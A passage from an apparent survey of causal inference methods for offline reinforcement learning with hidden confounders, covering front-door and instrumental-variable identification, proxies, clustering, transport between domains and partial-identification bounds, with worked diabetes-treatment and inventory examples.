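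An analyst uses a causal graph to check whether these criteria hold, but can test only part of the graph against the log. A missing arrow sometimes implies that two recorded variables are independent given others, and the data may contradict that implication. However, no log is enough to rule out a hidden common cause of an action and its outcome.

### Measuring what lies between action and outcome

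The front-door criterion allows a hidden common cause of the action and the outcome. It requires a recorded variable D that carries the whole effect of the action. The hidden cause must not influence D except through the action, and nothing else unrecorded may influence both D and the outcome. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_d P(d | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, d) P(x′)

Let X be whether a doctor prescribes the diabetes drug and D whether the patient takes it. As before, doctors prescribe it to 80% of patients with healthy kidneys and 20% of those with impaired kidneys. Suppose 90% of patients with a prescription take the drug, and 10% of those without one get it elsewhere and take it, regardless of kidney health. Among patients who take it, 90% of those with healthy kidneys and 40% of those with impaired kidneys reach the target. Among those who don't take it, the rates are 70% and 20%.

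The charts show success for 78% of patients with a prescription and 32% of the others, a gap of 46 points. The formula starts with the effect of taking the drug. Among takers, 80% of those with a prescription and 50% of those without succeeded. Half of all patients had a prescription, so the average is 65%. The same calculation for non-takers gives 45%. Prescribing to everyone would therefore succeed for 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 45% = 63% of patients, and prescribing to no one for 0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 45% = 47%, so the true effect of prescribing is 16 points.

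Neither half of the calculation is confounded. Kidney function affects who takes the drug only through the prescription, so the recorded link between prescribing and taking is causal. Comparing takers with non-takers who had the same prescription status blocks the path through kidney function. In a confounded MDP with a memoryless confounder, the same formula applies within each state, with the next state s′ replacing the outcome y.

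These assumptions can't be refuted from the log, because any table of frequencies for prescriptions, pill-taking and outcomes fits the front-door graph, provided that every combination of prescription and pill-taking occurs. If patients with impaired kidneys skipped their pills more often, or if the prescription came with useful advice about diet, the formula would still return a plausible but wrong number.

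### What it means when the do-calculus finds no formula

Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, use it to derive their results. In words, the rules are:

1. An analyst may add or remove an observation that carries no information about the outcome, given the actions and the other observations.
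2. An analyst may replace do(x) with the observation x if the other observations block every back-door path from X to the outcome.
3. An analyst may remove do(x) if the action has no effect on the outcome, given the other observations.

Each rule applies only when the graph meets a specific condition. If repeated use of the rules removes every do, the effect is identifiable. For example, the derivation of the back-door formula begins with P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | do(x), c) P(c | do(x)). Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(y | x, c), and rule 3 turns the second into P(c).

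In 2006 Shpitser and Pearl, and independently Huang and Valtorta, proved that the rules of do-calculus are complete. If a graph makes an effect identifiable, an algorithm can find a sequence of rules that derives a formula for it. If the algorithm fails, the effect is not identifiable, because two models with that graph produce the same distribution of recorded data but have different effects. The smallest graph on which it fails has an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of both. A confounded MDP contains that pattern at every step, once with the reward as Y and once with the next state as Y.

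When the algorithm fails, the graph's assumptions alone don't identify the effect. A graph shows only which variables directly influence which and where hidden causes may lie. It can't show that an effect is additive, that a hidden variable takes only two values, or that everyone responds equally to a reminder. Adding an assumption of this kind can make the effect identifiable, and each of the remaining methods relies on one. Particular records may also still determine the effect, because the failure applies to the graph as a whole and not to every dataset consistent with it. For example, if the behaviour policy always takes x, the recorded outcomes are already the outcomes of taking x.

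### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable changes the action, is unrelated to the hidden confounder and has no other influence on what follows. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the log contains one at every step. They impose four conditions, which must hold in each state:

- The instrument Z_t affects the next state and the reward only through the action.
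- It changes the probability of each action.
- It is independent of the hidden variable U_t, given the state.
- Its effect on the probability of each action is the same for every value of U_t. They call this effect the compliance, Δ.

With two actions, we can treat Z as a recommendation, so that Z = x recommends action x. Their weighting formula then implies

T(s, x, s′) = [P(x, s′ | s, Z = x) − P(x, s′ | s, Z ≠ x)] / [P(x | s, Z = x) − P(x | s, Z ≠ x)]

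To see why, write each probability in the numerator as an average over u. For instance,

P(x, s′ | s, Z = x) = Σᵤ P(u | s) π_b(x | s, u, Z = x) P(s′ | s, x, u)

Subtracting the matching expression for Z ≠ x leaves a difference between two action probabilities inside the sum. By the fourth condition, this difference is Δ for every u, so it factors out of the sum. Dividing by the denominator cancels Δ and leaves Σᵤ P(u | s) P(s′ | s, x, u), the interventional transition probability.

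In the diabetes example, suppose the clinic's software shows a reminder about the drug for a random half of patients. Doctors prescribe it to 90% of patients with healthy kidneys when the reminder appears and 70% when it doesn't. For patients with impaired kidneys, the rates are 30% and 10%. With the reminder, 60% of patients are treated, and 46.5% of all patients are treated and have a successful outcome. Without it, the figures are 40% and 33.5%. The formula gives the correct value, (0.465 − 0.335) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.65, without any data on kidney function.

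The log shows whether the reminder changes treatment, but not whether the other conditions hold. Equal compliance is the least plausible of those conditions. If the reminder raised treatment by 30 percentage points among patients with healthy kidneys and by 10 among the rest, the overall treatment rates could still be 60% and 40%, and nothing in the treated patients' records would look wrong. The formula would then give 0.775, which is an average success rate that weights patients by how much the reminder changed their treatment.

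Sometimes the log does reveal a violation. If the reminder raised the treatment rate from 60% to 100% among patients with healthy kidneys and didn't change it among the rest, the formula would give a success rate of 0.90 from treating everyone. But with the reminder, 49% of all patients would be treated and successful and 40% would be untreated, so the rate couldn't exceed 0.89 even if treatment succeeded for every untreated patient.

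To evaluate a policy over many steps, Fu and colleagues replace the ordinary weight π / π_b with one built from the instrument. In the first reminder example, for a policy that always treats, the new weight is +10 for a treated patient whose doctor saw the reminder, −10 for a treated patient whose doctor didn't, and 0 for an untreated patient. The ordinary weight for a treated patient would be 2. Without a memoryless confounder, the formula multiplies the weights from all steps so far, and after 10 steps the product can reach 10 billion in magnitude. The formula also needs trajectories that contain all the rewards that matter. If the confounder and the instrument are both memoryless, a Bellman equation holds with one weight per step, and short trajectories are enough.

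Liao and colleagues restrict how the hidden variable affects outcomes instead of assuming equal compliance. In their model, the variable may shift the average next state and reward, but by the same amount whichever action the agent takes. The two-environment construction violates this restriction because u determines the result of action 1 and has no effect on the result of action 2. Neither restriction is weaker than the other. An analyst who knows how doctors respond to reminders may prefer to defend equal compliance, while one who knows the physiology may prefer to defend additive effects.

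### A noisy record of the hidden variable

A log often contains only an imperfect measure of what the decision-maker saw. In the favourable environment, where the behaviour policy responds to u itself, suppose the log has a measure M that is wrong 10% of the time. Using M as if it were u in the back-door formula gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. This is closer to the true 0.75 than the unadjusted 0.5 is, but some confounding remains.

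If the analyst knows the error rate, the answer can be exact. The measure equals 1 on 30% of steps in the favourable environment and 70% in the unfavourable one, because

P(M = 1) = 0.9 P(u = 1) + 0.1 P(u = 2)

P(M = 2) = 0.1 P(u = 1) + 0.9 P(u = 2)

The four coefficients form a 2-by-2 error matrix. Inverting it gives P(u = 1) = (P(M = 1) − 0.1) / 0.8, which is 0.25 in the favourable environment and 0.75 in the unfavourable one.

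The same inversion works within each combination of action and next state. In the favourable environment, action 1 leads to state 1 on 18.75% of all steps. That 18.75% consists of 1.875% with M = 1 and 16.875% with M = 2, and the inversion assigns all these steps to u = 2. When action 1 leads to state 2, the inversion assigns the step to u = 1. The analyst can now apply the back-door formula, which gives 0.75 here and 0.25 in the unfavourable environment.

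For an error rate e, the formula is P(u = 1) = (P(M = 1) − e) / (1 − 2e). As e approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero and magnifies every sampling error. The last column of the table gives the number of steps needed to estimate P(u = 1) in the favourable environment with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

| Error rate | How often M = 1, favourable | How often M = 1, unfavourable | Factor that multiplies sampling error | Steps needed |
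|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 75% | 1 | 75 |
| 10% | 30% | 70% | 1.25 | About 130 |
| 40% | 45% | 55% | 5 | About 2,500 |
| 49% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 50 | About 250,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No inverse exists | No number is enough |

The answer is still identifiable when the measurement's error rate is 49%, but estimating it takes a lot of data. At exactly 50%, the measurement is no better than a coin toss, so the matrix has no inverse and the two environments are indistinguishable again.

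The method also needs the right error rate, and the rate must not depend on the action or the outcome. If the analyst assumes 5% when the true rate is 10%, the estimate in the favourable environment is 0.70, and nothing looks wrong. Assuming 20% would produce a negative share of steps for one combination, which would expose the mistake. A validation study that compares M with a perfect measurement could supply the rate, if M has the same error rate in the study and in the log.

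### Proxies and bridge functions

An analyst who doesn't know the error rate can still identify the dynamics with two measures, M₁ and M₂, whose errors are independent. These measures are called proxies. The analyst looks for a function h such that, for each value of u, the average of h(M₁) equals the probability that the action leads to the next state of interest. This h is called a bridge function because it connects a recorded variable to the effect of a hidden one.

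The analyst can't check that property directly without seeing u, but the second proxy provides equations for h. Suppose both measures are wrong 10% of the time, and the analyst doesn't know this. Among steps with action 1, the log shows the following:

- When M₂ = 2, the next state is state 1 on 90% of steps, and M₁ = 2 on 82%.
- When M₂ = 1, the next state is state 1 on 10% of steps, and M₁ = 2 on 18%.

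These frequencies are the same in both environments. They give two equations:

0.82 h(2) + 0.18 h(1) = 0.90

0.18 h(2) + 0.82 h(1) = 0.10

The solution is h(2) = 1.125 and h(1) = −0.125. Averaging h over all steps, whatever the action, gives 1.125 × 0.7 − 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.75 in the favourable environment and 1.125 × 0.3 − 0.125 × 0.7 = 0.25 in the unfavourable one. Inverting the error matrix would produce the same function, but the analyst has learned it from the log.

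In general, for each state s and action x, the analyst solves

E[h(M₁, s, x) | s, x, M₂] = P(s′ | s, x, M₂)

and then T(s, x, s′) = E[h(M₁, s, x) | s]. With continuous variables these become integral equations.

Three conditions must hold. Given the hidden variable and the state, M₁ must be independent of both the action and M₂. Given the hidden variable, the state and the action, M₂ must carry no further information about the next state. The proxies must also be informative enough to distinguish all the hidden variable's values, which is called completeness. An analyst can check whether the matrix linking the two proxies is invertible, but can't conclude from an invertible 2-by-2 matrix that the hidden variable has only two values. The analyst also can't verify from the log that the errors are independent. If M₂ were a copy of M₁, the equations would give h(2) = 0.9 and h(1) = 0.1, and the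 estimate would return to 0.66.

In sequential problems, the trajectory itself may contain proxies. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019) used past and present observations in this way to evaluate policies when part of the state is hidden, and Bennett and Kallus (2023) developed a version with bridge functions. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, adapt the approach to a learner that builds a model of its environment. Their Theorem 1 gives the distribution of the reward at step t under a target policy. It sums over recorded histories, weighting each by the target policy's action probabilities and by a product of matrices of the form

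W_k = P(O_k | O_{k−1}, x_k)⁻¹ P(O_k, o_{k−1} | O_{k−2}, x_{k−1})

Here O_k is the observation at step k, and capital letters stand for all the values a variable can take, so each P is a matrix or a vector. Every term in W_k comes from the log. The inverse plays the same role as solving for h, and the product carries the correction from one step to the next.

The method assumes that past observations contain information about the present hidden context. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos point out that this assumption fails when the context is drawn afresh at every step, so the method can't handle memoryless confounders.

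The theorem also requires an invertible, and therefore square, matrix linking the previous observation to the full state, both hidden and recorded. In the intensive care simulation, the observation takes four values and the hidden risk profile takes two, so the full state takes eight, and the resulting 8-by-4 matrix has no inverse. As stated, the theorem therefore doesn't cover the simulation, or any other case where the observation is just the recorded part of the state and the context varies. Richer measurements taken before each action could supply the missing information.

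The correction also applies only to rewards. The model estimates transitions as P(s′ | s, x), the average under the behaviour policy, so any confounding of the next state remains. In the simulation, the resulting policy earned about 1.4% more than one learned by simple averaging, a small gain that the theorem can't explain.

### Grouping trajectories that share a hidden cause

When the confounder is fixed for a whole trajectory, Kausik and colleagues sort the trajectories into groups that seem to share a hidden value. If the sorting is right, the hidden variable is constant within each group and can't confound anything there. A standard method then estimates the target policy's value V_u(π) in each group, and the overall value is

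V(π) = Σᵤ P(u) V_u(π)

where P(u) is the group's share of all trajectories.

Longer trajectories make the sorting more accurate. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, and a treatment succeeds 70% of the time in one type and 30% in the other. An analyst who knows these rates and assigns each patient to the more likely type will misclassify about 10% of patients after 10 treatments each and about 0.2% after 50. With one treatment per patient, the error rate would be 30%, and collecting data on more patients wouldn't reduce it.

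Theorem 7 of Kausik and colleagues gives conditions under which the value estimate comes within any chosen distance of the truth, with high probability:

- The number of hidden types is known, and the dynamics and policies don't change over time.
- Under every type, the behaviour policy's trajectories eventually forget their starting point. The typical time this takes is the mixing time.
- For any two types, some state-action pair occurs reasonably often under both and has clearly different transition probabilities.
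- The log covers the states and actions that the target policy would use.

Trajectories must be longer than a multiple of the mixing time, and that multiple grows with the logarithm of the number of trajectories. The required number of trajectories grows with the square of the horizon divided by the tolerated error.

The sorting method was tested on a sepsis simulator with each patient's diabetes status hidden. Glucose readings were also hidden during the sorting because they would have revealed that status. Over trajectories of 60 steps, the method generally led to better value estimates than a standard clustering algorithm with a random start. The simulator guarantees that the hidden variable has two possible values and never changes, so the test evaluates the algorithm but doesn't show whether real patients fit those assumptions.

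Those assumptions are only partly testable. An analyst can check whether the groups look distinct, but real frailty comes in degrees and changes over time, and a clustering algorithm will return the requested number of groups even when no distinct groups exist. Even when every group's dynamics are known, finding the best policy that ignores the hidden type is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

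### Latent-factor methods and the dispute over them

Clustering is one way to estimate the hidden variable from the data and then treat the estimate as recorded data. Wang and Blei (2019) proposed another well-known method, the deconfounder, for problems where each case receives many actions at once. For example, if a doctor prescribes ten drugs to frail patients and few to robust ones, the prescriptions contain a pattern that reflects frailty. The deconfounder fits a statistical model in which a hidden factor explains such patterns, estimates that factor for each patient and uses the estimate in the back-door formula. It assumes that no hidden variable confounds only one of the actions, because such a variable would not create a pattern across actions.

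D'Amour (2019) objected that this leads to a dilemma. If the prescriptions don't determine a patient's frailty exactly, the estimate contains an error that data from more patients can't remove, and different causal models can still fit the same records. If they do determine it exactly, no robust patient ever has a frail patient's prescriptions, so the log doesn't cover the comparisons that the back-door formula needs. Ogburn and colleagues (2019) made related criticisms and offered counterexamples.

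Wang and Blei replied that the counterexamples violate assumptions stated in their theorems. Those theorems avoid the dilemma in some cases. One covers the effects of a few actions when the other actions are enough to reveal the hidden factor, so the few can still vary for a given value of the factor. Another assumes that the hidden factor and the actions don't interact in their effect on the outcome. The reply is a fair defence of the theorems, but it means that in practice a pattern among the actions is not enough by itself, and identification also depends heavily on the extra assumptions about the outcome or the factor.

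*Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* adapts the idea to sequential data with a different assumption. Each hidden confounder must either stay constant within a trajectory, such as a patient's education, or be shared by all trajectories at a given time, such as the weather. With 1,000 patients and 50 visits each, this leaves 1,050 hidden values to estimate, compared with 50,000 if every patient could have a new one at every visit. The method fits these values together with models of the transitions and the behaviour policy, then uses the fitted values to simulate the target policy.

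This assumption avoids D'Amour's dilemma in principle. Data from many visits help to estimate each patient's hidden value, as data from many patients do for each date's value, so a single action needn't determine either, and the behaviour policy's actions can still vary given both. In a linear version of the model, the paper proves that the prediction error goes to zero as both the number of trajectories and their length grow. The error doesn't shrink if the model allows a separate hidden value for each visit by each patient, or if it allows only patient-level values when time-varying confounders exist.

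In a simulation in the same paper, the unrestricted model fitted the training data best but predicted the target policy's value less accurately than the two-way model, so a good fit can be misleading here. The two-way assumption excludes unobserved confounders specific to one patient on one day, such as temporary distress, which is a serious restriction for medical records. The assumption is easier to defend for prices in a chain of shops, where holidays and local incomes may account for most of what managers respond to.

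### Moving identified components between domains

A learner may also have to act in a different place from where the data were recorded. Even perfectly identified dynamics from one hospital may be wrong for another. Liao and colleagues study a case in which no single source has all the right dynamics but two sources together do. Their example is a policy against a strain of influenza in a target region. One source covers the same strain in regions with different populations, and the other covers related strains in the target region.

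Their method needs a recorded variable W that affects the next state but is independent of the action and the hidden confounder, given the state. For the target environment, marked with an asterisk, the formula is

P*(s′ | s, do(x)) = Σ_w P⁽¹⁾(s′ | s, w, do(x)) P⁽²⁾(w | s)

Source 1 provides the effect of the action for each value of w, and source 2 provides the frequency of each value. Suppose W records whether a diabetes patient catches an infection between visits. Half the patients at hospital 1 do. The drug there works for 70% of patients without an infection and 40% of those with one, which is 55% overall. Hospital 2 uses a different version of the drug but has the same infection rate as the target hospital, 10%. Hospital 1's version would then work for 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 67% of patients in the target hospital.

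The first factor contains do(x), and the records of source 1 may be confounded, so Liao and colleagues estimate it with an instrument Z and their additive assumption. They find a function g that satisfies

E⁽¹⁾[g(S, X, W) − S′ | S, Z] = 0

and average it over W using source 2. Their completeness condition asks a lot of the instrument. With two actions and two values of W, it must take at least four values in each state, and it must influence W as well as the action.

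The equation identifies the average next state and, with the reward in place of S′, the average reward. A full transition function gives the whole distribution of next states, which the average doesn't determine. For example, an average HbA1c of 7.5% could mean that every patient reaches 7.5%, or that half reach 6% and half reach 9%, and the two cases could have very different values. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the next state follows a normal distribution with a known variance around the identified average.

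They also describe a general procedure in which the analyst first uses instruments or proxies to identify what each source can provide. An existing algorithm then searches for a way to combine these pieces, given a graph that marks which mechanisms may differ between domains. Like the do-calculus, the algorithm is complete, so if it fails, no formula follows from the graph and the available pieces.

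The marks on the graph are assumptions. In the hospital example, the drug must work equally well at hospital 1 and the target hospital among patients with the same recorded state and infection status. Kidney function must also have the same distribution among patients in each state. Records from the two sources can't confirm either assumption, because neither source includes patients at the target hospital taking the drug.

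## Bounds on transitions, rewards and policy values

An analyst who can't defend any of these assumptions can still use the log to bound each transition probability, reward and policy value, and the bounds are sometimes narrow enough to be useful. This approach is called partial identification, and the set of values consistent with the data and assumptions is called the identified set.

### Ranges that need no further assumptions

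In the decomposition of P(y | s, do(x)), the log leaves one factor free: the rate at which x would have led to y in cases that received another action. Setting that factor to its extremes, 0 and 1, gives

P(x | s) P(y | s, x) ≤ P(y | s, do(x)) ≤ P(x | s) P(y | s, x) + 1 − P(x | s)

Bareinboim and colleagues call these limits the natural bounds and credit them to Robins (1989) and Manski (1990). The same reasoning works for rewards if the analyst knows that every reward lies between two numbers a and b. Write R̃(s, x) for the average recorded reward. Then R(s, x) is at least

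P(x | s) R̃(s, x) + (1 − P(x | s)) a

and at most the same expression with b in place of a. The width of the range is (1 − P(x | s))(b − a), the share of cases that received another action times the spread of possible rewards. This width is the same for any sample size.

In the inventory shop, a day's profit is 0 or 1, and the manager usually takes the wrong action because of a hidden operating error. The ranges for average profit are as follows.

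| Action | How often the manager takes it | Recorded average profit | Range for the true average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the inventory (x = s) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Doesn't match (x ≠ s) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.18 |

Both true averages are near the top of their ranges, because the action that the manager didn't take would usually have made a profit.

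With two actions and no further assumptions, the two ranges always overlap, so the log doesn't show which action is better. In the clinic where age was the hidden cause, the recovery rate is between 0 and 0.8 under treatment 0 and between 0.2 and 0.4 under treatment 1. Switching everybody from treatment 0 to treatment 1 could therefore change the recovery rate by anything from −0.6 to 0.4. The range for such a difference always has a width of 1 and includes zero. Without data it would run from −1 to 1, so the log halves its width.

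If the behaviour policy never takes x in state s, the range is the whole interval from a to b, so the formula accounts for missing coverage as well as confounding. These bounds are useless for an action measured on a continuous scale, such as an exact dose. Any single dose has a probability of zero, so the log cannot narrow the range for that dose unless the analyst assumes that similar doses have similar effects.

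### The causal Bellman equation

To bound the value of a policy, the analyst has to propagate these ranges over time. The log leaves a transition probability of 1 − P(x | s) unassigned, and the analyst may distribute it over the next states in any way. The policy's value is highest if all of this probability goes to the best next state and lowest if it all goes to the worst.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, build the optimistic choice into the Bellman equation for a fixed number of steps. Juliani and colleagues extend the result to problems that run forever with discounting. In their version, V̄(s) is the solution of

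V̄(s) = maxₓ { P(x | s) [ R̃(s, x) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, x) V̄(s′) ] + (1 − P(x | s)) [ b + γ max_s′ V̄(s′) ] }

The first bracket is the ordinary Bellman calculation on recorded quantities. The second covers cases that received another action. For these, we assume that x would have earned the largest possible reward and led to the best possible state. No policy that uses only recorded states can have a value greater than V̄(s).

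The analyst can solve the equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to it. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on a single solution. Juliani and colleagues prove this assuming that every action has positive probability in every state.

In the inventory shop, b = 1 and γ = 0.9. The solution has the same value in both states, and matching the inventory gives the maximum:

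V̄ = 0.1 (0.1 + 0.9 V̄) + 0.9 (1 + 0.9 V̄) = 0.91 + 0.9 V̄

This gives V̄ = 9.1, while the true optimum is 8.2. Without the log, an analyst would know only that no policy can be worth more than 10. The log therefore halves the gap between the upper bound and the true optimum, from 1.8 to 0.9.

Zhang and Bareinboim give equations for the lower and upper bounds on the value of any fixed policy. The lower bound uses a and the worst next state where the upper bound uses b and the best next state. At each step, the equations weight the recorded quantities by the probability that an action drawn independently from the target policy would match the recorded action, and the extreme values by the probability that it would not.

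| Policy | Chance of disagreeing with the manager each day | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order only when full | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Order only when empty | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

In this shop, the width of each range is 10 times the chance of disagreement. A policy that usually does what the manager did has a narrow range, and the best policy has the widest.

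These bounds are sharp, meaning that some model consistent with the data and assumptions attains each end. An upper bound of 20 on the value of the best policy would also be correct, but looser than necessary. The upper bound of 9.1 is attained by a shop with the same records in which every action the manager didn't take would certainly have made a profit. The log doesn't rule out that shop, so no analysis can lower the bound without adding an assumption.

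But modest knowledge of the system can tighten the bounds. In Zhang and Bareinboim's windy gridworld, each step and each gust of wind moves the agent by at most one square. An analyst who knows this can compute the bound using the best state within reach instead of the best state anywhere on the grid. A clinician could likewise exclude a fall in HbA1c from 11% to 6% between two visits a week apart. Zhang and Bareinboim's ranges for the gridworld were consistent with the true values even without the limit on movement.

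Large problems require approximations that can make the bounds invalid. For robots with continuous actions, Juliani and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to the recorded actions. They average over that distribution instead of taking the best action, and search for the best next state only near the current one. The average can be lower than the maximum, so the computed value may be below the true optimum. Li and colleagues train a deep Q-network on the lower-bound equation and estimate the worst next state by sampling states at random. A random sample can miss the worst state, which makes the lower bound too high.

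### Combining logs from different behaviour policies

A second log from a different behaviour policy can narrow the ranges if the dynamics are the same, as in the example of the two hospitals, and it can also show which action is better. Suppose a second manager runs the inventory shop and reacts to the operating error in the opposite way, matching the order to the inventory when the error occurs and not otherwise. This manager matches on 90% of days and earns an average of 0.9 a day, which is more than any manager who can't see the error could earn.

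From the second log, the average profit is between 0.81 and 0.91 for matching and between 0.09 and 0.99 for not matching. Neither log alone is enough to tell which action earns more. With both logs, the bounds are 0.81–0.91 for matching and 0.09–0.19 for not matching, so matching earns more on average, although neither average is identifiable.

Li and colleagues combine logs by computing V̄ from each and keeping the smallest value for each state. The second log alone gives 9.9 in the shop, so they would keep 9.1. Intersecting the logs' ranges for each action before planning never gives a looser bound. It can give a tighter one because each log is most informative about the actions its behaviour policy preferred, while an upper bound on the best policy's value computed from one log depends on the action that log covers worst.

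### How ranges widen over time

In the inventory shop, the ranges for value are as wide, relative to what is possible, as the ranges for a single day's profit, because both states are equally valuable. When one state is much worse than another, uncertainty about transitions accumulates.

Suppose that at each visit half of the diabetes patients who are on target get a drug, and 90% of those treated are on target at the next visit. The analyst also knows that patients who lose control never regain it. If everyone is treated, the chance of staying on target from one visit to the next is between 0.45 and 0.95, a range that covers half of the possible values. For a patient who starts on target, the expected number of on-target visits over the next 10 is between 0.8 and 7.6, which covers 68% of the possible values. If the chance of staying on target were the recorded 90%, the expected number would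 be 5.9.

The calculation assumes a memoryless confounder, which lets the analyst bound each step separately. If the hidden variable persists, a recorded outcome counts as an outcome of the target policy only when the current action and all earlier ones agree with that policy. One example is the policy of ordering only when the inventory is empty. The manager follows it on 90% of days, so with a memoryless confounder the range for average profit on the tenth day has a width of 0.1. Without that assumption, only the 35% of trajectories in which the manager followed the policy on all ten days are informative, and the width is 0.65. For the policy of ordering only when the inventory is full, only one in 10 billion trajectories would match.

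Bareinboim and colleagues derive bounds of this second kind for any finite sequence of decisions. In their example, the two-stage treatment for alcohol dependence, physicians start with medication for 98.5% of one group of patients. The bounds computed from the log place the probability of one of the two possible responses after two months between 0.419 and 0.434 if everyone in the group starts with medication, and between 0.007 and 0.992 if everyone starts with behavioural therapy. The true values are 0.426 and 0.450, so the initial treatments differ little in this respect, but we can't infer that from the log.

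### Limiting the strength of the confounding

Assumption-free ranges allow for hidden variables that completely determine who gets which action. An analyst who considers this unrealistic can set a limit on their influence. The sensitivity model does so with the parameter Γ. The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. The model assumes that, for every value u of the hidden variable,

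1/Γ ≤ [odds of x given s and u] / [odds of x given s] ≤ Γ

With Γ = 2, for example, knowing the hidden variable could at most double or halve the odds. Bruns-Smith and Zhou attribute this version to Tan (2012), whose model is a variant of an earlier one by Rosenbaum.

The assumption limits how unrepresentative the records can be. The weights that would correct the records, π_b(x | s) / π_b(x | s, u), depend on the unrecorded u, but Kausik and colleagues show that Γ confines each of them to the interval between

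α = P(x | s) + (1 − P(x | s)) / Γ and β = P(x | s) + (1 − P(x | s)) Γ

The weights must also average 1. The lower bound on the effect comes from giving bad outcomes as much weight as these rules allow, and the upper bound from giving them as little as possible. (Kausik and colleagues state the limits in this order; Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, print the corresponding limits the wrong way round.)

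In the diabetes charts, half the patients got the drug, and 80% of those treated reached their target. If Γ = 2, the weights are between 0.75 and 1.5. Giving each failure a weight of 1.5 raises the failures' share from 20% to 30%, so the success rate if everyone were treated is at least 70%. A weight of 0.75 lowers their share to 15%, so the success rate is at most 85%. Without the requirement that the weights average 1, multiplying 80% by 0.75 and 1.5 would give a range of 60% to 120%, which is valid but far from sharp.

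The table shows the results of applying the method to both choices, in the version of the example where 40% of untreated patients reached their target. In that example, the true share of patients who would reach their target is 65% if everyone gets the drug and 55% if nobody does.

| Γ | Success rate if everyone gets the drug | Success rate if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 75% to 83% | 33% to 50% |
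| 2 | 70% to 85% | 30% to 55% |
| 3 | 60% to 87% | 27% to 60% |
| 4 | 50% to 87.5% | 25% to 62.5% |
| No limit | 40% to 90% | 20% to 70% |

The doctors in this example treat 80% of patients with healthy kidneys and 20% of the others, so the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, compared with even odds overall. The correct value is therefore Γ = 4. An analyst who assumed Γ = 2 would get a range for the drug that excludes the true value.

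The two environments with identical logs give another check on sharpness. Their confounding has Γ = 5, and the method bounds the chance that action 1 leads to state 1 between 0.25 and 0.75, the true chances in the unfavourable and favourable environments. A narrower range would exclude the true chance in at least one of them.

The gain over several steps can be large. In the example where patients who lose control never regain it, setting Γ = 2 narrows the bounds on the expected number of visits on target from 0.8–7.6 to 4.6–6.7.

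### Sensitivity bounds for many decisions

Applying the model to a sequence of decisions is harder, because a trajectory's weight is the product of the weights at each decision. If each of those is between 0.75 and 1.5, the weight of a ten-decision trajectory could be anywhere from 0.06 to 58. Kallus and Zhou warn that an analyst who allows arbitrary confounders with memory may need to be "exponentially conservative". Each of the main methods avoids this by restricting the hidden variable.

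Namkoong and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, assume that the hidden variable affects only one decision in the sequence, so the uncertain weight enters once instead of multiplying across decisions. They argue this is plausible for two healthcare problems, managing sepsis and choosing developmental interventions for autistic children, and test their method on simulations of both.

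The sepsis simulation compared a policy that gives antibiotics with one that doesn't, using data that was generated with a true Γ of 5. A method's design sensitivity is roughly the largest Γ at which its bounds can still separate the policies given unlimited data. A simpler bound had a design sensitivity of 1.75, so it could not separate the policies at the true level of confounding. The proposed bound, computed by minimising a loss function, could separate them because its design sensitivity was 5.6. Both methods were applied to the same data with the same hidden variable, so the simpler bound failed only because it is looser.

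The result depends on restricting the confounding to one decision. A doctor who sees something unrecorded at admission will often see something unrecorded the next day too, and the bounds don't cover that case. The margin between 5.6 and 5 is also small, and only a simulator's designers can know that the true value is 5.

Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every decision but require a form of memorylessness. They study the long-run average reward in problems without an end point, where the reward depends on the recorded state. The quantity they bound is a ratio w(s), the share of time the target policy would spend in state s divided by the share the behaviour policy spent there. The ratio must satisfy a balance condition for every state s′:

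w(s′) = E[ w(S) π(X | S) / π_b(X | S, U) | the next state is s′ ]

The time the target policy spends in a state must equal the flow of cases into that state. The analyst knows only the limits that Γ places on π_b(X | S, U), so many different ratios w may satisfy this condition. The bounds are the lowest and highest average rewards that these ratios give. In the two environments with identical logs, the behaviour policy spends half its time in state 1. If the target policy always takes action 1 and Γ = 5, w(1) can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and the average reward is between 0.25 and 0.75.

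Kallus and Zhou prove that these bounds are sharp, but computing them is difficult. A linear program can quickly check whether a proposed ratio is allowed, but finding the extreme ratios is a non-convex problem, and the exact reformulation grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. They therefore use gradient descent in a gridworld with a hidden confounder. Gradient descent can stop at a ratio that isn't the most extreme, which makes the reported range too narrow. For an analyst who wants a guarantee, this is worse than a range that is too wide.

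Their paper also states, incorrectly in general, that a hidden trait fixed for each individual satisfies its memorylessness condition. The condition requires w to be the same for every value of the trait. If a treatment keeps one type of patient healthy and does nothing for another, a change of policy will affect the time spent in each state differently for the two types. Bruns-Smith and Zhou exclude such persistent traits from their method.

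That method, robust fitted-Q iteration, changes one step of ordinary fitted-Q methods. They average the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and the robust version replaces this average with the lowest one that the sensitivity model allows, which is

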